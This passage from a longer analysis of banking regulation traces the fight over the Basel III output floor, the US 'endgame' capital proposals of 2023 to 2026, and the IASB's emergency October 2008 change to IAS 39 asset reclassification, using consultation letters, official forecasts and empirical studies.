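Supporters also expected the rules to improve risk management, because a bank must collect years of data on defaults before it can use the advanced approaches. Most officials at the large American banks told the GAO that Basel II was an improvement. But they said they had already been working on better risk measurement for some years, so much of the benefit might have come without new capital rules.

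A lower minimum does not necessarily mean that banks hold less capital, since most keep more than the rules require. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that banks' capital relative to their assets did not change on average after approval. It rose at well-capitalised banks and fell at weakly capitalised ones, where the minimum matters most.

The argument against internal models is that banks have an incentive to understate their risks. A bank's shareholders keep the profits from risky lending but can lose no more than they have invested, and creditors or taxpayers bear the rest. The less capital a bank has, the more it gains from understating its risks, and the less a regulator can do to punish it afterwards. Better modelling skill does not solve this, because a skilled bank can also understate risk more convincingly. Ward (2002) argued in *The Supervisory Approach*, two years before the final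 accord, that relying on banks' own estimates would be unsafe without stronger penalties for excessive risk. He added that foreign regulators could hardly observe how strictly a supervisor applied such rules, so enforcement would diverge between countries that formally followed the same standard.

The second problem is specific to international standards. A national regulator can inspect the models it approves, but the Basel Committee had to trust supervisors in 13 countries to do so, and each was responsible for banks that compete with banks in the other countries. The committee eventually responded by keeping internal models but adding the output floor.

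## Public records of the fight over the output floor and the US endgame rules

The Basel Committee took three years to agree on the output floor, and nine years later several governments have yet to apply it in full. The dispute left far more public records than the one over Basel II, including consultation letters, votes, official forecasts and a lawsuit. Readers can use them to trace the banks' objections from the first Basel draft into national law. Private contacts mostly remain hidden, though a few became public in the United States.

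### The proposals of 2014 and 2016

The Basel Committee's *Capital floors* (2014) proposed to replace a temporary floor, left over from Basel I, with a permanent one tied to the standardised approaches. The committee wanted to limit the damage from faulty models and measurement errors, and to make banks' capital ratios easier to compare. Behn and colleagues later confirmed the worry about models and measurement with their German loan data. The 2014 paper covered only the floor's design and gave no percentage. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BCBS consults on capital floors* (2015), the committee planned to publish the level at the end of 2015, but it did so two years late.

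In March 2016 the committee went further and proposed to restrict the models themselves. Debevoise's *Basel Committee Proposes Constraints on Use of Internal Model Approaches* (2016) reported that banks would no longer be allowed to model loans to certain large companies and financial institutions, that their other estimates would have to meet minimum values, and that they would have less choice of method. EY (2016) explained that the excluded borrowers default so rarely that banks have little data from which to estimate their risk. A week later the committee published its *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016), which used data from 35 large international banks to study why risk weights varied so much between banks that used models.

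The March 2016 paper also gave the first range for the floor, 60% to 90%. The table applies that range to an invented bank with 100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standardised approach and 62 billion under its own models.

| Floor | Risk-weighted assets the bank must count | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 billion | 4.96 billion |
| 60% | 62 billion | 4.96 billion |
| 70% | 70 billion | 5.6 billion |
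| 72.5% | 72.5 billion | 5.8 billion |
| 75% | 75 billion | 6 billion |
| 90% | 90 billion | 7.2 billion |

At the bottom of the range, the floor would not have raised this bank's requirement, and at the top it would have raised it by 45%. By publishing such a wide range, the committee left the most valuable question, the level of the floor, open to negotiation.

### The banks' letters

The BBA (2015), the British banks' association, and a coalition of the IIF, GFMA, ISDA and CREFC responded to the floor paper on the last day for comments. The coalition claimed to represent the largest participants in banking and financial markets. The IIF (2016) submitted an 83-page response to the 2016 paper, and The Clearing House (2016), which spoke for large American banks, also responded.

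The IIF began by saying that it was "fully supportive" of the goal of reducing the variation in risk weights, and the four associations also opened with support for the committee's work. Such statements cause problems for researchers who score letters by their vocabulary, because the disagreement was about means. Large banks wanted to keep their models and make them more consistent through common definitions and closer checks by supervisors. They also insisted that the committee keep its governors' promise not to raise requirements significantly, as Dombret did when he turned against the floor that November.

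### Europe, the United States and the 2017 agreement

American banks had much less to lose from a floor. Since 2011 US regulators had stopped them from using models to hold less capital than the general rules required, and EY noted that the United States would keep relying on its annual stress tests instead of banks' internal ratings. American banks also sell many of their home loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies. European banks tend to keep theirs, and their models gave those loans very low risk weights. A high floor would therefore have affected mainly European banks, the kind of unequal effect that Haselmann and his co-authors linked to opposition by regulators.

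In early January 2017 the committee postponed the meeting where its governors were to approve the package. Later that month Patrick McHenry, a senior Republican in the US House of Representatives, demanded that the Federal Reserve stop negotiating abroad until President Trump had appointed his own officials. Politicians in both Europe and the United States were now urging their bank supervisors to refuse concessions or leave the talks.

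They still agreed in December 2017 on a final package that set the floor at 72.5%, according to the Basel Committee's *High-level summary of Basel III reforms*. Press reports said that in the last dispute France and Germany would accept no more than roughly 70%, while the Americans wanted 75%. For the invented bank, the difference between those two floors was 400 million of capital.

The banks had won several concessions by then. The floor would start at 50% in 2022 and reach its full level only in 2027, and during those years supervisors could limit the resulting rise in a bank's risk-weighted assets to 25%. Banks kept the foundation version of internal ratings for large companies and other banks, which the 2016 proposal would have moved to the standardised approach. The committee also dropped the 1.06 multiplier it had added in 2004, which alone cut requirements for modelled credit risk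 by almost 6%. But the committee had still imposed a limit on internal models that the largest European banks and several of their governments opposed, and had set it only slightly below the middle of the published range.

### The American proposal of July 2023

In the United States, the unfinished part of Basel III became known as the "endgame". Michael Barr, President Biden's appointee as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the work. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators proposed a rule for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks above that size had failed a few months earlier. The agencies forecast that the rule would raise required common equity, the best-quality capital, by about 16% across the affected banks and about 19% at the largest ones. Two of the Federal Reserve's six governors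 voted against it, including Michelle Bowman, a former community banker.

The American plan would have abolished internal models for credit risk, which made it stricter than the Basel agreement and gave the banks their most effective complaint. For a $300,000 mortgage on a $400,000 house, Basel's standardised approach sets a risk weight of 30%, which means $7,200 of capital at 8%. The American plan set 50%, or $12,000. The agencies chose the higher figure because smaller American banks already used a 50% weight for ordinary mortgages, and the Basel figure would have given large banks an advantage over them, which community banks had complained about in 2001. The plan went above 50% for borrowers with small deposits, and housing groups objected that these are often first-time buyers.

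The banks also complained of double counting. The Federal Reserve's annual stress test estimates how much a large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and the Fed uses the result to set part of the bank's capital requirement. The estimate already included losses from fraud, lawsuits and sudden falls in the value of securities. The 2023 plan added new charges for the same risks without changing the stress test. Supporters replied that the two requirements serve different purposes, because the minimum covers losses at any time and the stress buffer keeps a bank above that minimum after a shock. This is sound in principle, but it does not show that the combined requirement was the right size, and the agencies had not set the two together.

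The banks' third argument was that families, farmers and small firms would pay more for loans or borrow elsewhere. Barr answered in October 2023 that the higher requirements on lending would add at most about 0.03 percentage points to the cost of the average loan portfolio, because most of the extra capital was for trading and operational risk. On a loan of $300,000, that is $90 a year. Like the regulators' 2010 estimate for Basel III, this one came from the people proposing the rule, and particular borrowers could face larger increases than the average. But in their public campaign the banks concentrated on mortgages and small businesses, where the extra cost was small, and said much less about trading desks, where it was large.

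### Letters, advertisements and the threat of a lawsuit

The Bank Policy Institute, which had taken over the Clearing House's lobbying work, ran television and online advertisements against the rule. In September 2023 it and other trade associations sent the agencies a letter arguing that their reliance on unpublished data breached the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules. Such a letter lays the ground for a lawsuit, and the threat was credible, as big banks showed when they sued the Federal Reserve in 2024 over its stress tests. *Washington nonprofit Better Markets sues Federal Reserve over capital rule overhaul* (Price and Schroeder, 2026) describes those suits as some of the first of their kind in recent memory.

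Many of the letters came from outside banking. Civil rights organisations objected to the treatment of mortgages, renewable-energy developers to the risk weight on a type of investment that finances wind and solar farms, and farm groups to the cost of derivatives. A law firm's analysis, which the industry publicised, counted about 97% of the letters as opposed or seriously concerned. That total counts a request to change one risk weight the same as a demand to withdraw the whole rule, so it is weak evidence of how much of the plan people disliked. It does fit what Pagliari and Young found about allies outside finance.

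In March 2024 Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, told Congress to expect "broad and material changes". In September Barr announced a new plan that would raise capital requirements for the largest banks by 9%, less than half the original figure. Banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets would be exempt from nearly all of the changes. He lowered the risk weights on mortgages and said the public comments had persuaded him on several points.

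This step comes closest to meeting Commain's test for influence. The rule moved a long way in the direction the banks had asked for, and the official responsible explained why. The president, the vice chair and the majority on the Federal Reserve's board were the same as in 2023, so an election does not explain the change. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from the prospect of losing in court, since a careful regulator would respond to either by rewriting the same provisions. Some of the changes corrected real weaknesses, and the public may be no worse off for those.

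The agencies never formally published the softer plan. The board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, whose agreement they needed, was divided over it, and in November Donald Trump won the presidential election. Barr stepped down as vice chair early in 2025 but stayed on as a governor. Bowman became vice chair that June.

### The March 2026 package

On 19 March 2026 the three agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued new proposals (EY, *US Basel III Proposal*, 2026). The main change in scope raised the threshold for full application from $100 billion in assets to $700 billion, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). Federal Reserve staff published their forecast of the effects in a memo, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the memo's figures for the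 largest banks.

| Change | Effect on required common equity |
|---|---|
| Final Basel III rules | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge on systemically important banks | −3.8% |
| Stress tests: smaller assumed losses from trading and operational risk | −4.3% |
| Stress tests: other changes | +1.9% |
| Total | −4.8% |

Each line by itself is modest, and the one with "Basel" in its name is an increase. The reductions are in the other proposals, two of which, the surcharge and the stress tests, concern requirements that the United States had set above the international minimum or added to it. A reader who saw only the Basel line would conclude that the United States had adopted slightly tougher rules.

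Barr, the only governor to vote against the package, valued the cut in the surcharge at $33 billion in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026). Including an earlier relaxation of the leverage ratio, he put the total reduction in Tier 1 capital for the systemically important banks at 6%, or $60 billion. American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reported a Federal Reserve official's estimate of $20 billion to $21 billion, which left out the stress tests and the leverage ratio. The estimates are consistent, because if the 3.8% surcharge cut is worth $33 billion, the 2.4% net cut from the Basel and surcharge changes is worth about $21 billion. Which total to use depends on whether the changes form one policy, and the staff presented them as parts of one review.

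Supporters argue that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the financial crisis, an increase of over $1 trillion. They say the surcharge has grown with the economy and inflation even where a bank has become no riskier, because the formula uses fixed coefficients. They also argue, as the Federal Reserve (2026) did in a speech a week before the vote, that high requirements have pushed mortgages and business loans towards lenders that bank supervisors do not oversee. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, expected the proposal to bring banks back into the mortgage market, which they had sidelined. Powell, who had voted to publish the 2023 plan, also supported publishing this one, saying in a statement from the Federal Reserve (2026) that some elements of the post-crisis rules "may warrant recalibration".

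Barr agreed with parts of this, including some refinements to the surcharge, but he objected to how far the changes went and to the reasons for some of them. For example, when the Federal Reserve designed the surcharge, it expected short-term borrowing from financial markets, which can vanish in a panic, to account for 20% of banks' scores, but the share turned out to be about 30%. The staff proposed to bring it down to 20%, as "originally intended". Barr concluded instead that the banks depended on this risky funding more than expected and should therefore hold more capital against it.

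The two sides also disagree about double counting. Aiken and colleagues expected the gentler stress tests to offset the new charges, leaving requirements for trading and operational risk roughly unchanged. Barr calculated that the changes to market risk and the stress tests would together cut the largest banks' total requirements by 5.8%. The staff's table does not separate trading from operational risk, so readers cannot reconcile the two estimates.

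### What became of the floor in the United States

The 2026 package, like the 2023 plan, would abolish the advanced approaches. American banks would lose the right to model credit risk, which large banks won in 2004. Twenty years on, the loss would be fairly small for them, because the general rules already limit how much capital their models can save. An output floor in the United States would then restrain only banks' models of market risk.

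The proposal rejects the floor for those models. Barr pointed out that it also caps a bank's capital requirement for market risk at the standardised result. Suppose a bank has 900 billion of risk-weighted assets for loans and other business, and its trading adds 100 billion under the standard method or 50 billion under its models. Basel's floor applies to the total, so it requires at least 72.5% of 1,000 billion, or 725 billion. The bank already counts 950 billion, so the floor has no effect. It could bind only if trading made up more than 27.5% of the standardised total. The cap matters more, because if markets become volatile and the bank's models give 130 billion for trading, Basel would require it to count 130 billion and the American proposal only 100 billion.

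Dropping the floor therefore frees little capital at a typical American bank. Barr was more worried that it would encourage other countries to drop the floor too, including those where banks still model their loans and the floor has a large effect, and set off a "race to the bottom". He also counted more than 20 significant ways in which the proposal fell below the Basel standard. The staff described the proposal as "generally" consistent with the standard and attributed the differences to American markets, accounting and law. Critics also argued that the plan conflicts with the Dodd-Frank Act's limit on models and that the agencies had ignored the problem (Hill, 2026, *Feds' Capital Revamp Has A Dodd-Frank Problem, Critics Say*).

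### The consultation of 2026 and the state of the rule

Large banks were broadly pleased, and this time they disagreed mainly with each other. One indicator in the surcharge divides a bank's short-term market borrowing by its risk-weighted assets, which lowers the score of a bank with a large loan book. The Federal Reserve proposed removing the division by risk-weighted assets. Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America objected, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which lend less, supported the change.

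Banks also asked for relief on credit lines they can cancel at any time, such as the unused part of a credit card limit. Banks currently need no capital for these lines. Under the proposal, a bank would count 10% of the unused amount, so an untouched limit of $10,000 would count as a loan of $1,000. Banks said this could make them cut back on credit. Regulators replied that banks might not cancel the lines in a crisis. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reported that bank executives and lawyers no longer expected significant changes to the final text.

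In September Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sued the Federal Reserve and Bowman, alleging that she had held private talks with banks about an open consultation, in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act. Campbell (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses Bowman, Fed of 'rigging' comment process*, reported the claim that she had coached bankers on what to write. The suit cites a Bloomberg report that she told Wall Street leaders to support the plans and stop asking for exceptions. In November the Federal Reserve asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were still pending, according to Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*. No court had ruled on the allegations by then. If the Bloomberg report is right, the banks had very close access to Bowman, but she was pressing them to support plans that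 apparently already gave them what they wanted.

No final rule existed at the start of December 2026. The Federal Reserve had finalized its change to the leverage ratio in November 2025 and its stress-test reforms, by six votes to one, in September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote on the Basel rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). Bankers expected the new surcharge at about the same time.

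### Europe, Britain and Canada

The European Union applied most of the package from January 2025, three years after the date originally agreed in Basel. The committee had approved one year of that delay because of the pandemic. The EU's output floor rises from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030.

European law also changes the standardised total to which the floor percentage applies. Lowering the standard risk weights in that total weakens the floor without changing the percentage. Basel gives a company without a credit rating a weight of 100%. Until the end of 2032, EU banks may use 65% in the floor calculation if they estimate the company's chance of default at no more than 0.5%. The EU allows this because few European companies have ratings, the same problem that German politicians raised in 2002. But the relief depends on the bank's own default estimate, which the floor exists to check. For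 a loan of 100 million to such a company, the floor then requires the bank to count 47.1 million instead of 72.5 million.

Safe mortgages get similar relief. If a bank's past losses have been low, the risk weight on the part of the loan up to 55% of the property's value can fall from 20% to 10%. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that its version would raise minimum capital requirements by 6.4% to 8.4% on average by 2030. The European Banking Authority's estimates for the Basel text without such adjustments were roughly twice as high.

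The Commission has twice postponed the new market-risk rules, first to January 2026 and then to January 2027, arguing each time that European banks should not face them before their American and British competitors. In January 2025 the Bank of England's regulatory arm delayed the British start by a year, to January 2027, saying it wanted to see what the United States would do. It kept 2030 as the date for the full floor and expected the package to raise requirements by less than 1%. A few weeks later Canada, which had started early and reached 67.5%, stopped raising its floor until further notice, citing uncertainty about other countries' plans.

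| Jurisdiction | Floor starts | Floor reaches 72.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Basel timetable, after the pandemic delay | 2023 | 2028 |
| Canada | 2023 | Paused at 67.5% |
| European Union | 2025 | 2030 |
| United Kingdom | 2027 | 2030 |
| United States, as proposed in 2026 | No floor | No floor, and no credit models |

### How national adoption weakens a standard

One reluctant regulator on the Basel Committee can hold the others back, but it still has to negotiate with them and agree to a common text. Governments can then turn that text into law without each other's agreement. Each can delay the rules or lower a risk weight, and the committee can only publish a critical review. In 2014 it graded the EU's version of the earlier Basel III rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU kept the main provisions at issue.

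A delay in one country becomes an argument for delay in others. A British bank could cite the US delay in 2025, and a French bank could cite both the US and British delays. Each government acted reasonably on its own terms, because banks do compete across borders, but together they kept the market-risk rules from taking effect in three of the largest financial centres for years. Banks needed to stop the rules in only one large country, because banks elsewhere could then cite the delay without much campaigning of their own.

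The same freedom allows a country to be stricter than the international standard, as the American agencies tried to be in 2023. This made their rule easier to attack, because opponents could present themselves as defenders of the standard. The opponents stopped making this argument once the United States proposed rules weaker than the standard.

### Lobbying, elections and appointments

Comparing the American forecasts for the largest banks can separate the causes only roughly, because the forecasts cover slightly different groups of banks and sets of rules.

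| Plan | Forecast change in required capital | Who led the work |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | +19% | Barr |
| September 2024 | +9% | Barr |
| March 2026 | −4.8%, or +1.4% for the Basel rules alone | Bowman |

The proposed increase in capital requirements shrank by about ten percentage points while the same people were in charge, after the letters, the advertisements and the threat of a lawsuit. Lobbying is the best explanation for most of that. The later move from an increase to a cut came after an election and a change of leadership, and appointments probably explain most of it. Bowman had voted against the 2023 plan on the day it appeared, before the campaign began, and the suit by Better Markets, if its claims are true, describes a regulator who was ahead of the banks.

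The two causes are partly connected. The campaign took up fourteen months before Barr offered a compromise, and the election two months later changed the government. If the agencies had finished the rule early in 2024, Bowman would have had to repeal a rule already in force, which takes longer and is easier to challenge in court. Banks may also have influenced who was appointed, but consultation files contain no evidence either way.

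The 2017 Basel agreement shows that a standard can survive a change of government. The first Trump administration's officials signed it, including the output floor, although McHenry had wanted them to stop negotiating. At the time, the agreement required little of American banks and a lot of European ones. The 2023 endgame rule required a great deal of American banks, and no one in the negotiations had the power to make American officials who sided with the banks follow the agreed text.

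## The emergency change to accounting rules in October 2008

Accounting rules determine how much capital a bank has, and so help determine whether it meets the minimum that capital rules set. In October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) changed one of its accounting rules within days, after the European Commission threatened to override it. Official texts give dates for nearly every step, and banks' published accounts show which banks used the change.

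### How a falling bond price reaches a bank's capital

Under fair value accounting, a bank records an asset at its current market price. Under amortised cost, it records the price it paid, adjusted gradually towards the sum the borrower is due to repay, and writes the asset down only when there is evidence that the borrower will not pay in full.

Suppose a bank has 90 million of capital and 1,000 million of risk-weighted assets, which include a bond it bought for 100 million. The borrower has never missed a payment, but fewer and fewer investors are willing to buy the bond. Its price falls to 95 million by 1 July and to 80 million by 30 September. The table ignores tax and small changes in risk-weighted assets.

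| Treatment | Recorded value on 30 September | Loss since purchase | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair value throughout | 80 million | 20 million | 7% |
| Amortised cost throughout | 100 million | None | 9% |
| Switch from fair value to cost, backdated to 1 July | 95 million | 5 million | 8.5% |

Under fair value, the bank falls below the minimum ratio of 8%. The backdated switch puts it above the minimum again, although it has raised no money and still owns the same bond. The board allowed this kind of switch in October 2008.

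IAS 39, the standard then in force, sorted assets by what the bank meant to do with them. Banks recorded trading assets at fair value and counted each price change as profit or loss. They also recorded assets "available for sale" at fair value, but put the changes in a reserve within shareholders' equity. They recorded loans, and bonds they meant to keep until repayment, at amortised cost. A bank could not move an asset out of the trading category, whereas American rules allowed this in rare circumstances.

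Both methods had respectable defenders in *Banking Crisis* (2008), the House of Commons Treasury Committee's transcript of evidence from that November. Russell Picot, speaking for British banks, gave the example of a loan made at 5% when the market had since come to demand 10%. If the loan has five years to run, its fair value is about 81% of the sum lent, and the bank records the difference as a loss even if it intends to hold the loan and the borrower pays in full. Charles Cronin of the CFA Institute, which represents investment analysts, replied that the market rate had risen because borrowers had become less likely to pay. Cronin was right about many mortgage bonds in 2008, but prices in a market without buyers can also fall further than expected losses justify, as Picot argued.

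### The EU's hold over the board and the carve-out of 2004

When the EU endorsed one of the board's standards, the Commission could delete words from it but not add any. Accountants call such a deletion a carve-out, and the EU had already made two from IAS 39.

The dispute began over how banks account for hedges. Banks use derivatives to protect themselves against changes in interest rates, and the accounting standard IAS 39 required them to record derivatives at fair value. Many banks also treat customers' current accounts as stable long-term funding and hedge them as a pool. IAS 39 did not let them account for the hedge and the deposits together, so a sound hedge could make profits look volatile. In 2003 President Jacques Chirac of France warned of "nefarious consequences for financial stability", according to Accountancy Age's *IFRS update spring 2006* (2006). Euromoney reported that he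 was acting on the banks' behalf and had threatened to keep the standard out of European law.

The board offered some concessions in March 2004. The European Commission then gave member states the options of endorsing part of the standard, exempting banks from it, or delaying it. The Commission settled on partial endorsement and left out two provisions. One prevented banks from hedging core deposits as a portfolio, and the other let companies choose fair value for almost any financial instrument, including their own debts.

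GlobalCapital's *Proposed Changes To IAS 39 Lead To Regulatory Headache In Europe* called the outcome a coup for the French banks, which had campaigned most visibly for the hedging change. A Commission statement carried by Mondo Visione, a financial news site, attributed the complaint about hedging to the majority of European banks. However, the accounting firm Deloitte wrote that many banks would still prefer full adoption, in a letter published as IAS Plus' *Deloitte letter to EFRAG re IAS 39 'carve out'*. The fair value carve-out resulted more from a conflict with EU company law and from central banks' and supervisors' fears that companies would misuse the option.

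The EU gave up the fair value carve-out in 2005, after the board had narrowed the option, but kept the one on hedging. Accountants at Ernst & Young told Accountancy Age in 2006 that the hedging carve-out was "a transitional situation", but it outlasted the crisis. The board did not rewrite its hedging rules to match, and Picot said British banks ignored the European exception. In 2008, under the same threat of a carve-out, the board changed the standard itself for every country that used it.

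### From a summit to EU law in eleven days

| Date in October 2008 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 | The leaders of France, Britain, Germany and Italy, meeting in Paris, demand the same rules as foreign competitors for moving assets out of the trading category |
| 7 | EU finance ministers urge the IASB and its American counterpart to act, and welcome the Commission's readiness to bring forward measures |
| Week of 6 | The trustees who oversee the IASB agree to waive the normal consultation |
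| 13 | The IASB adopts the amendment, backdated to 1 July |
| 14 | The EU's technical advisers recommend endorsement |
| 15 | Member states approve it unanimously, and the Commission makes it law |

The finance ministers expected a solution by the end of the month, in time for banks' third-quarter accounts, according to the Commission's announcement in Mondo Visione's *Accounting Standards* (2008). The board considered an eight-day consultation but decided not to consult at all. The technical advisers, the European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG), also skipped their consultation, according to EFRAG's *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*.

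Sir David Tweedie, the board's chairman, told the Treasury Committee that he had faced "a blunt threat to blow the organisation away". Charlie McCreevy, the EU's internal market commissioner, had said in a speech that legislation for a new carve-out was ready. By Tweedie's account, the legislation would have deleted the restrictions on moving assets out of the trading category. Banks could have moved them at the original purchase price, and outsiders would not have known, because the Commission had no power to add disclosure rules. The board's own amendment required banks to disclose which assets they had moved and what those assets were currently worth.

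Tweedie also feared losing the United States, which was considering adopting international standards. He thought another European exception would have persuaded the Americans that no global standard was possible. He admitted that he had thought of resigning (*Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change*, Accountancy Age, 2008). He had good reason to stress the threat, since the committee's chairman opened the questioning with the words "spineless" and "caved in". But the ministers' published conclusions and the dates support his account. The United States never required or allowed its own listed companies to switch, so the concession did not secure American adoption.

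### Three more requests

On 15 October, the day the amendment became law, the Commission announced that it would propose further changes by the end of the month, "by all legal means if necessary", according to IAS Plus' *EC Declaration on IAS 39 and IFRS 7* (2008). Its letter of 27 October asked for three changes in time for the year-end accounts, which IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008) lists:

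- Banks should be able to move assets that they had themselves chosen to record at fair value.
- The board should clarify whether banks had to value separately the credit derivatives inside certain complex securities.
- When an asset available for sale lost value for good, part of the fall in its price should stay out of profit.

This time the resistance was stronger. Germany's accounting standards committee, the DRSC (2008), opposed any change made only for the EU and warned that the Americans might respond by changing their rules too, starting a "race to the bottom". Stephen Haddrill of the Association of British Insurers called the letter "lamentable". Banks also had doubts about the method. Picot welcomed the October amendment but wanted the board to follow its procedures for any further changes, and the Swiss bank UBS said in submissions published by the IASB (2008) that public comment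 periods were necessary.

The board held public meetings in London, the United States and Japan. John Hill, a board member, said it had heard "loud and clear" that future changes needed full consultation and coordination with the Americans, Canham reported in The Accountant. Tweedie said in 2009 that the board had acted on each of the Commission's concerns, in remarks posted by IAS Plus, but it did not grant them all. IAS 39 never allowed banks to move assets they had chosen to record at fair value, and it kept the existing write-down rule for assets available for sale. The board could resist more easily than in early October because it had allies, and because each further carve-out would have isolated Europe from a standard that 113 countries were using by Tweedie's count.

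The board also tried to repair its own position. Tweedie conceded that it had no equivalent of the American securities regulator, which oversees the American standard setter. The trustees had already proposed a monitoring group of public authorities with a veto over the appointment of trustees, and they created it in 2009. They were also changing the board's funding. Paul Boyle, head of Britain's accounting regulator, told the Treasury Committee that the board had once relied on donations, some of them substantial, from large companies, which led to accusations that donors were buying influence. Under the new arrangement, each country paid roughly in proportion to the size of its economy. Britain raised its share, about £700,000, through a levy of at most about £2,000 per company.

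### Which banks used the option

Use of the change was more common in samples of larger banks. About a third of 219 European banks made extensive use of it in their 2008 accounts. *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39*, a survey by the audit firm Mazars, found that 11 of 12 European banks had used it.

Among the 219 banks, those that used the option moved assets worth on average 3.9% of their total assets and 131% of the book value of their equity. The second figure is much larger because banks have little equity relative to their assets. If a bank moves assets worth 131% of its equity and their price then falls by 10%, it avoids recording a loss of about 13% of its equity. The option raised the average reported return on equity of the banks that used it from −1.4% to 1.3%.

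The banks that Mazars surveyed moved almost 111 billion euros of assets out of the trading category and 190 billion out of the available-for-sale category, most of the latter at Commerzbank and Dexia. By doing so they avoided 13.5 billion euros of losses, a modest amount compared with the losses they still recorded, which reduced their reserves for available-for-sale assets by more than 65 billion.

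The most thorough study is *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis* (Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske, 2023), which covers 302 listed banks in 39 countries. Of these, 124 used the option in 2008, and 82 raised their regulatory capital by doing so. This added 19.1 billion euros of capital in total, about 9% of what the banks obtained or preserved that year by all the methods the study measured. Government support supplied 107.8 billion. Banks almost stopped using the option once the right to backdate expired, and it added only 0.5 billion in 2009.

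Weakly capitalised banks made the most use of the new option to reclassify assets. Banks with capital buffers above the median were about 19 percentage points less likely to use it than those below. Weaker banks may have wanted to report better profits as well as protect their capital, so Bischof and colleagues looked for a case that would separate the two motives. Some supervisors ignored all or part of the price changes on assets classed as available for sale when they measured a bank's capital. Under those supervisors, reclassifying these assets protected less capital but had the same effect on the published accounts, and banks were 17 to 26 percentage points less likely to do it. This is good evidence that banks used the accounting change to meet capital requirements.

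The relief did not last. In the harsh scenario of the 2011 European stress test, 28 banks that had gained capital from the option fell to an average capital ratio of 6.7% for 2012, against 8.3% for 20 other banks. Between September 2008 and July 2012, shares of banks that gained capital this way lost roughly half their value, while shares of other banks lost less than a fifth. Bischof and colleagues do not claim that the option caused this, and it probably did not, because the banks that chose it were already weaker. Investors did lose information, however, as only 42 of the 124 banks published everything the amendment required. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened at banks that gained a lot of capital and disclosed too little.

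### Banks, governments and the crisis

It is unclear whether the governments were speaking for their banks. A staff paper for the IASB noted that "some banks" wanted to move asset-backed securities and possibly some leveraged loans. *Fair Value Reclassifications of Financial Assets during the Financial Crisis* (Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske, 2012), an earlier version of the 302-bank study, reports that the IIF had a leading role in lobbying for the change. IIF members were about 16 percentage points more likely than other banks to use the option. But the estimate was not statistically significant within the EU, and the comparison did not control for bank size, so it may show only that large international banks used the option more.

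Several witnesses in London blamed France. Haddrill said that the French government was putting pressure on the Commission. He recalled that in the earlier dispute, British officials had suspected that French banks feared what fair value would reveal about their funding, but he did not know whether this was still true. The data fit this explanation poorly. Only 5 of the 19 French banks in the larger study used the option in 2008, compared with 13 of 21 in Italy and 6 of 10 in Britain. Revue Banque observed that most large European banks, unlike their French competitors, applied the change from 1 July. French banks may have lobbied for protection they turned out not to need, and the count does not separate large banks from small ones. Still, the banks that gained most were spread across Europe.

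Governments also had their own reasons to want the change. On the day of the amendment, newspapers reported that European governments had pledged about $2.5 trillion in guarantees for bank debt. A finance minister who might soon have to rescue a bank would want its reported losses to be smaller, even if the bank had not asked for this. The Commission openly described the change as a way to mitigate the effects of the turmoil in financial markets. Every member state voted for it, including those with few banks that stood to gain.

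Consultation letters usually show what firms asked for, but there was no consultation on the October 2008 change. The nearest substitute is an earlier consultation on whether to extend fair value. Paul Chisnall of the British Bankers' Association said that it drew about 160 letters, that more than half opposed the extension, and that central banks, bank supervisors and some audit firms sided with the banks. Chisnall was a lobbyist, but his account suggests that many officials agreed with the banks before the crisis.

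Under Commain's test, governments clearly influenced the rule, because it changed as they had asked and the chairman said their threat was the reason. The banks' influence over the governments is plausible, but nobody has published a letter or minutes that would show it. The episode is therefore better evidence that governments can coerce a private standard setter than that firms captured it.

### Equal terms with American banks

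European leaders justified their demand by saying that American banks already had the option. Tweedie thought this legitimate "up to a point". American rules did allow such transfers, but also set stricter conditions for writing down the assets afterwards, which discouraged banks from making the transfers.

The board's staff had proposed adding guidance on write-downs, based on the American rules. At the meeting on 13 October, members pointed out that copying the option without the write-downs would not level the playing field, according to IAS Plus' *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39*. Tweedie replied that the immediate issue was political, and the board voted 11 to 2 to delete the guidance. There was also a technical case for deleting it, since some members thought the American tests were inferior and nobody could reconcile the two systems in a day.

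| Rules | Moving assets out of trading | Write-downs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| American | In rare circumstances | Stricter |
| International, before October 2008 | Not allowed | Looser |
| International, after the amendment | In rare circumstances, at first backdated to 1 July | Looser |

European banks received more generous treatment than either the international or the American rules had offered before. Bischof and colleagues found that only six American banks, out of more than 600, used the option in the American rules during the crisis. Few American banks recorded many assets at fair value, so the figures don't allow a clean comparison with European banks, but American banks gained little from the option.

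The Commission's later requests weaken the argument further. ISDA (2008), the derivatives industry's association, warned the Commission on 23 October that two of its proposals would move international rules away from American ones. It advised against presenting the letter as an attempt to level the playing field, because that could be "construed as misleading".

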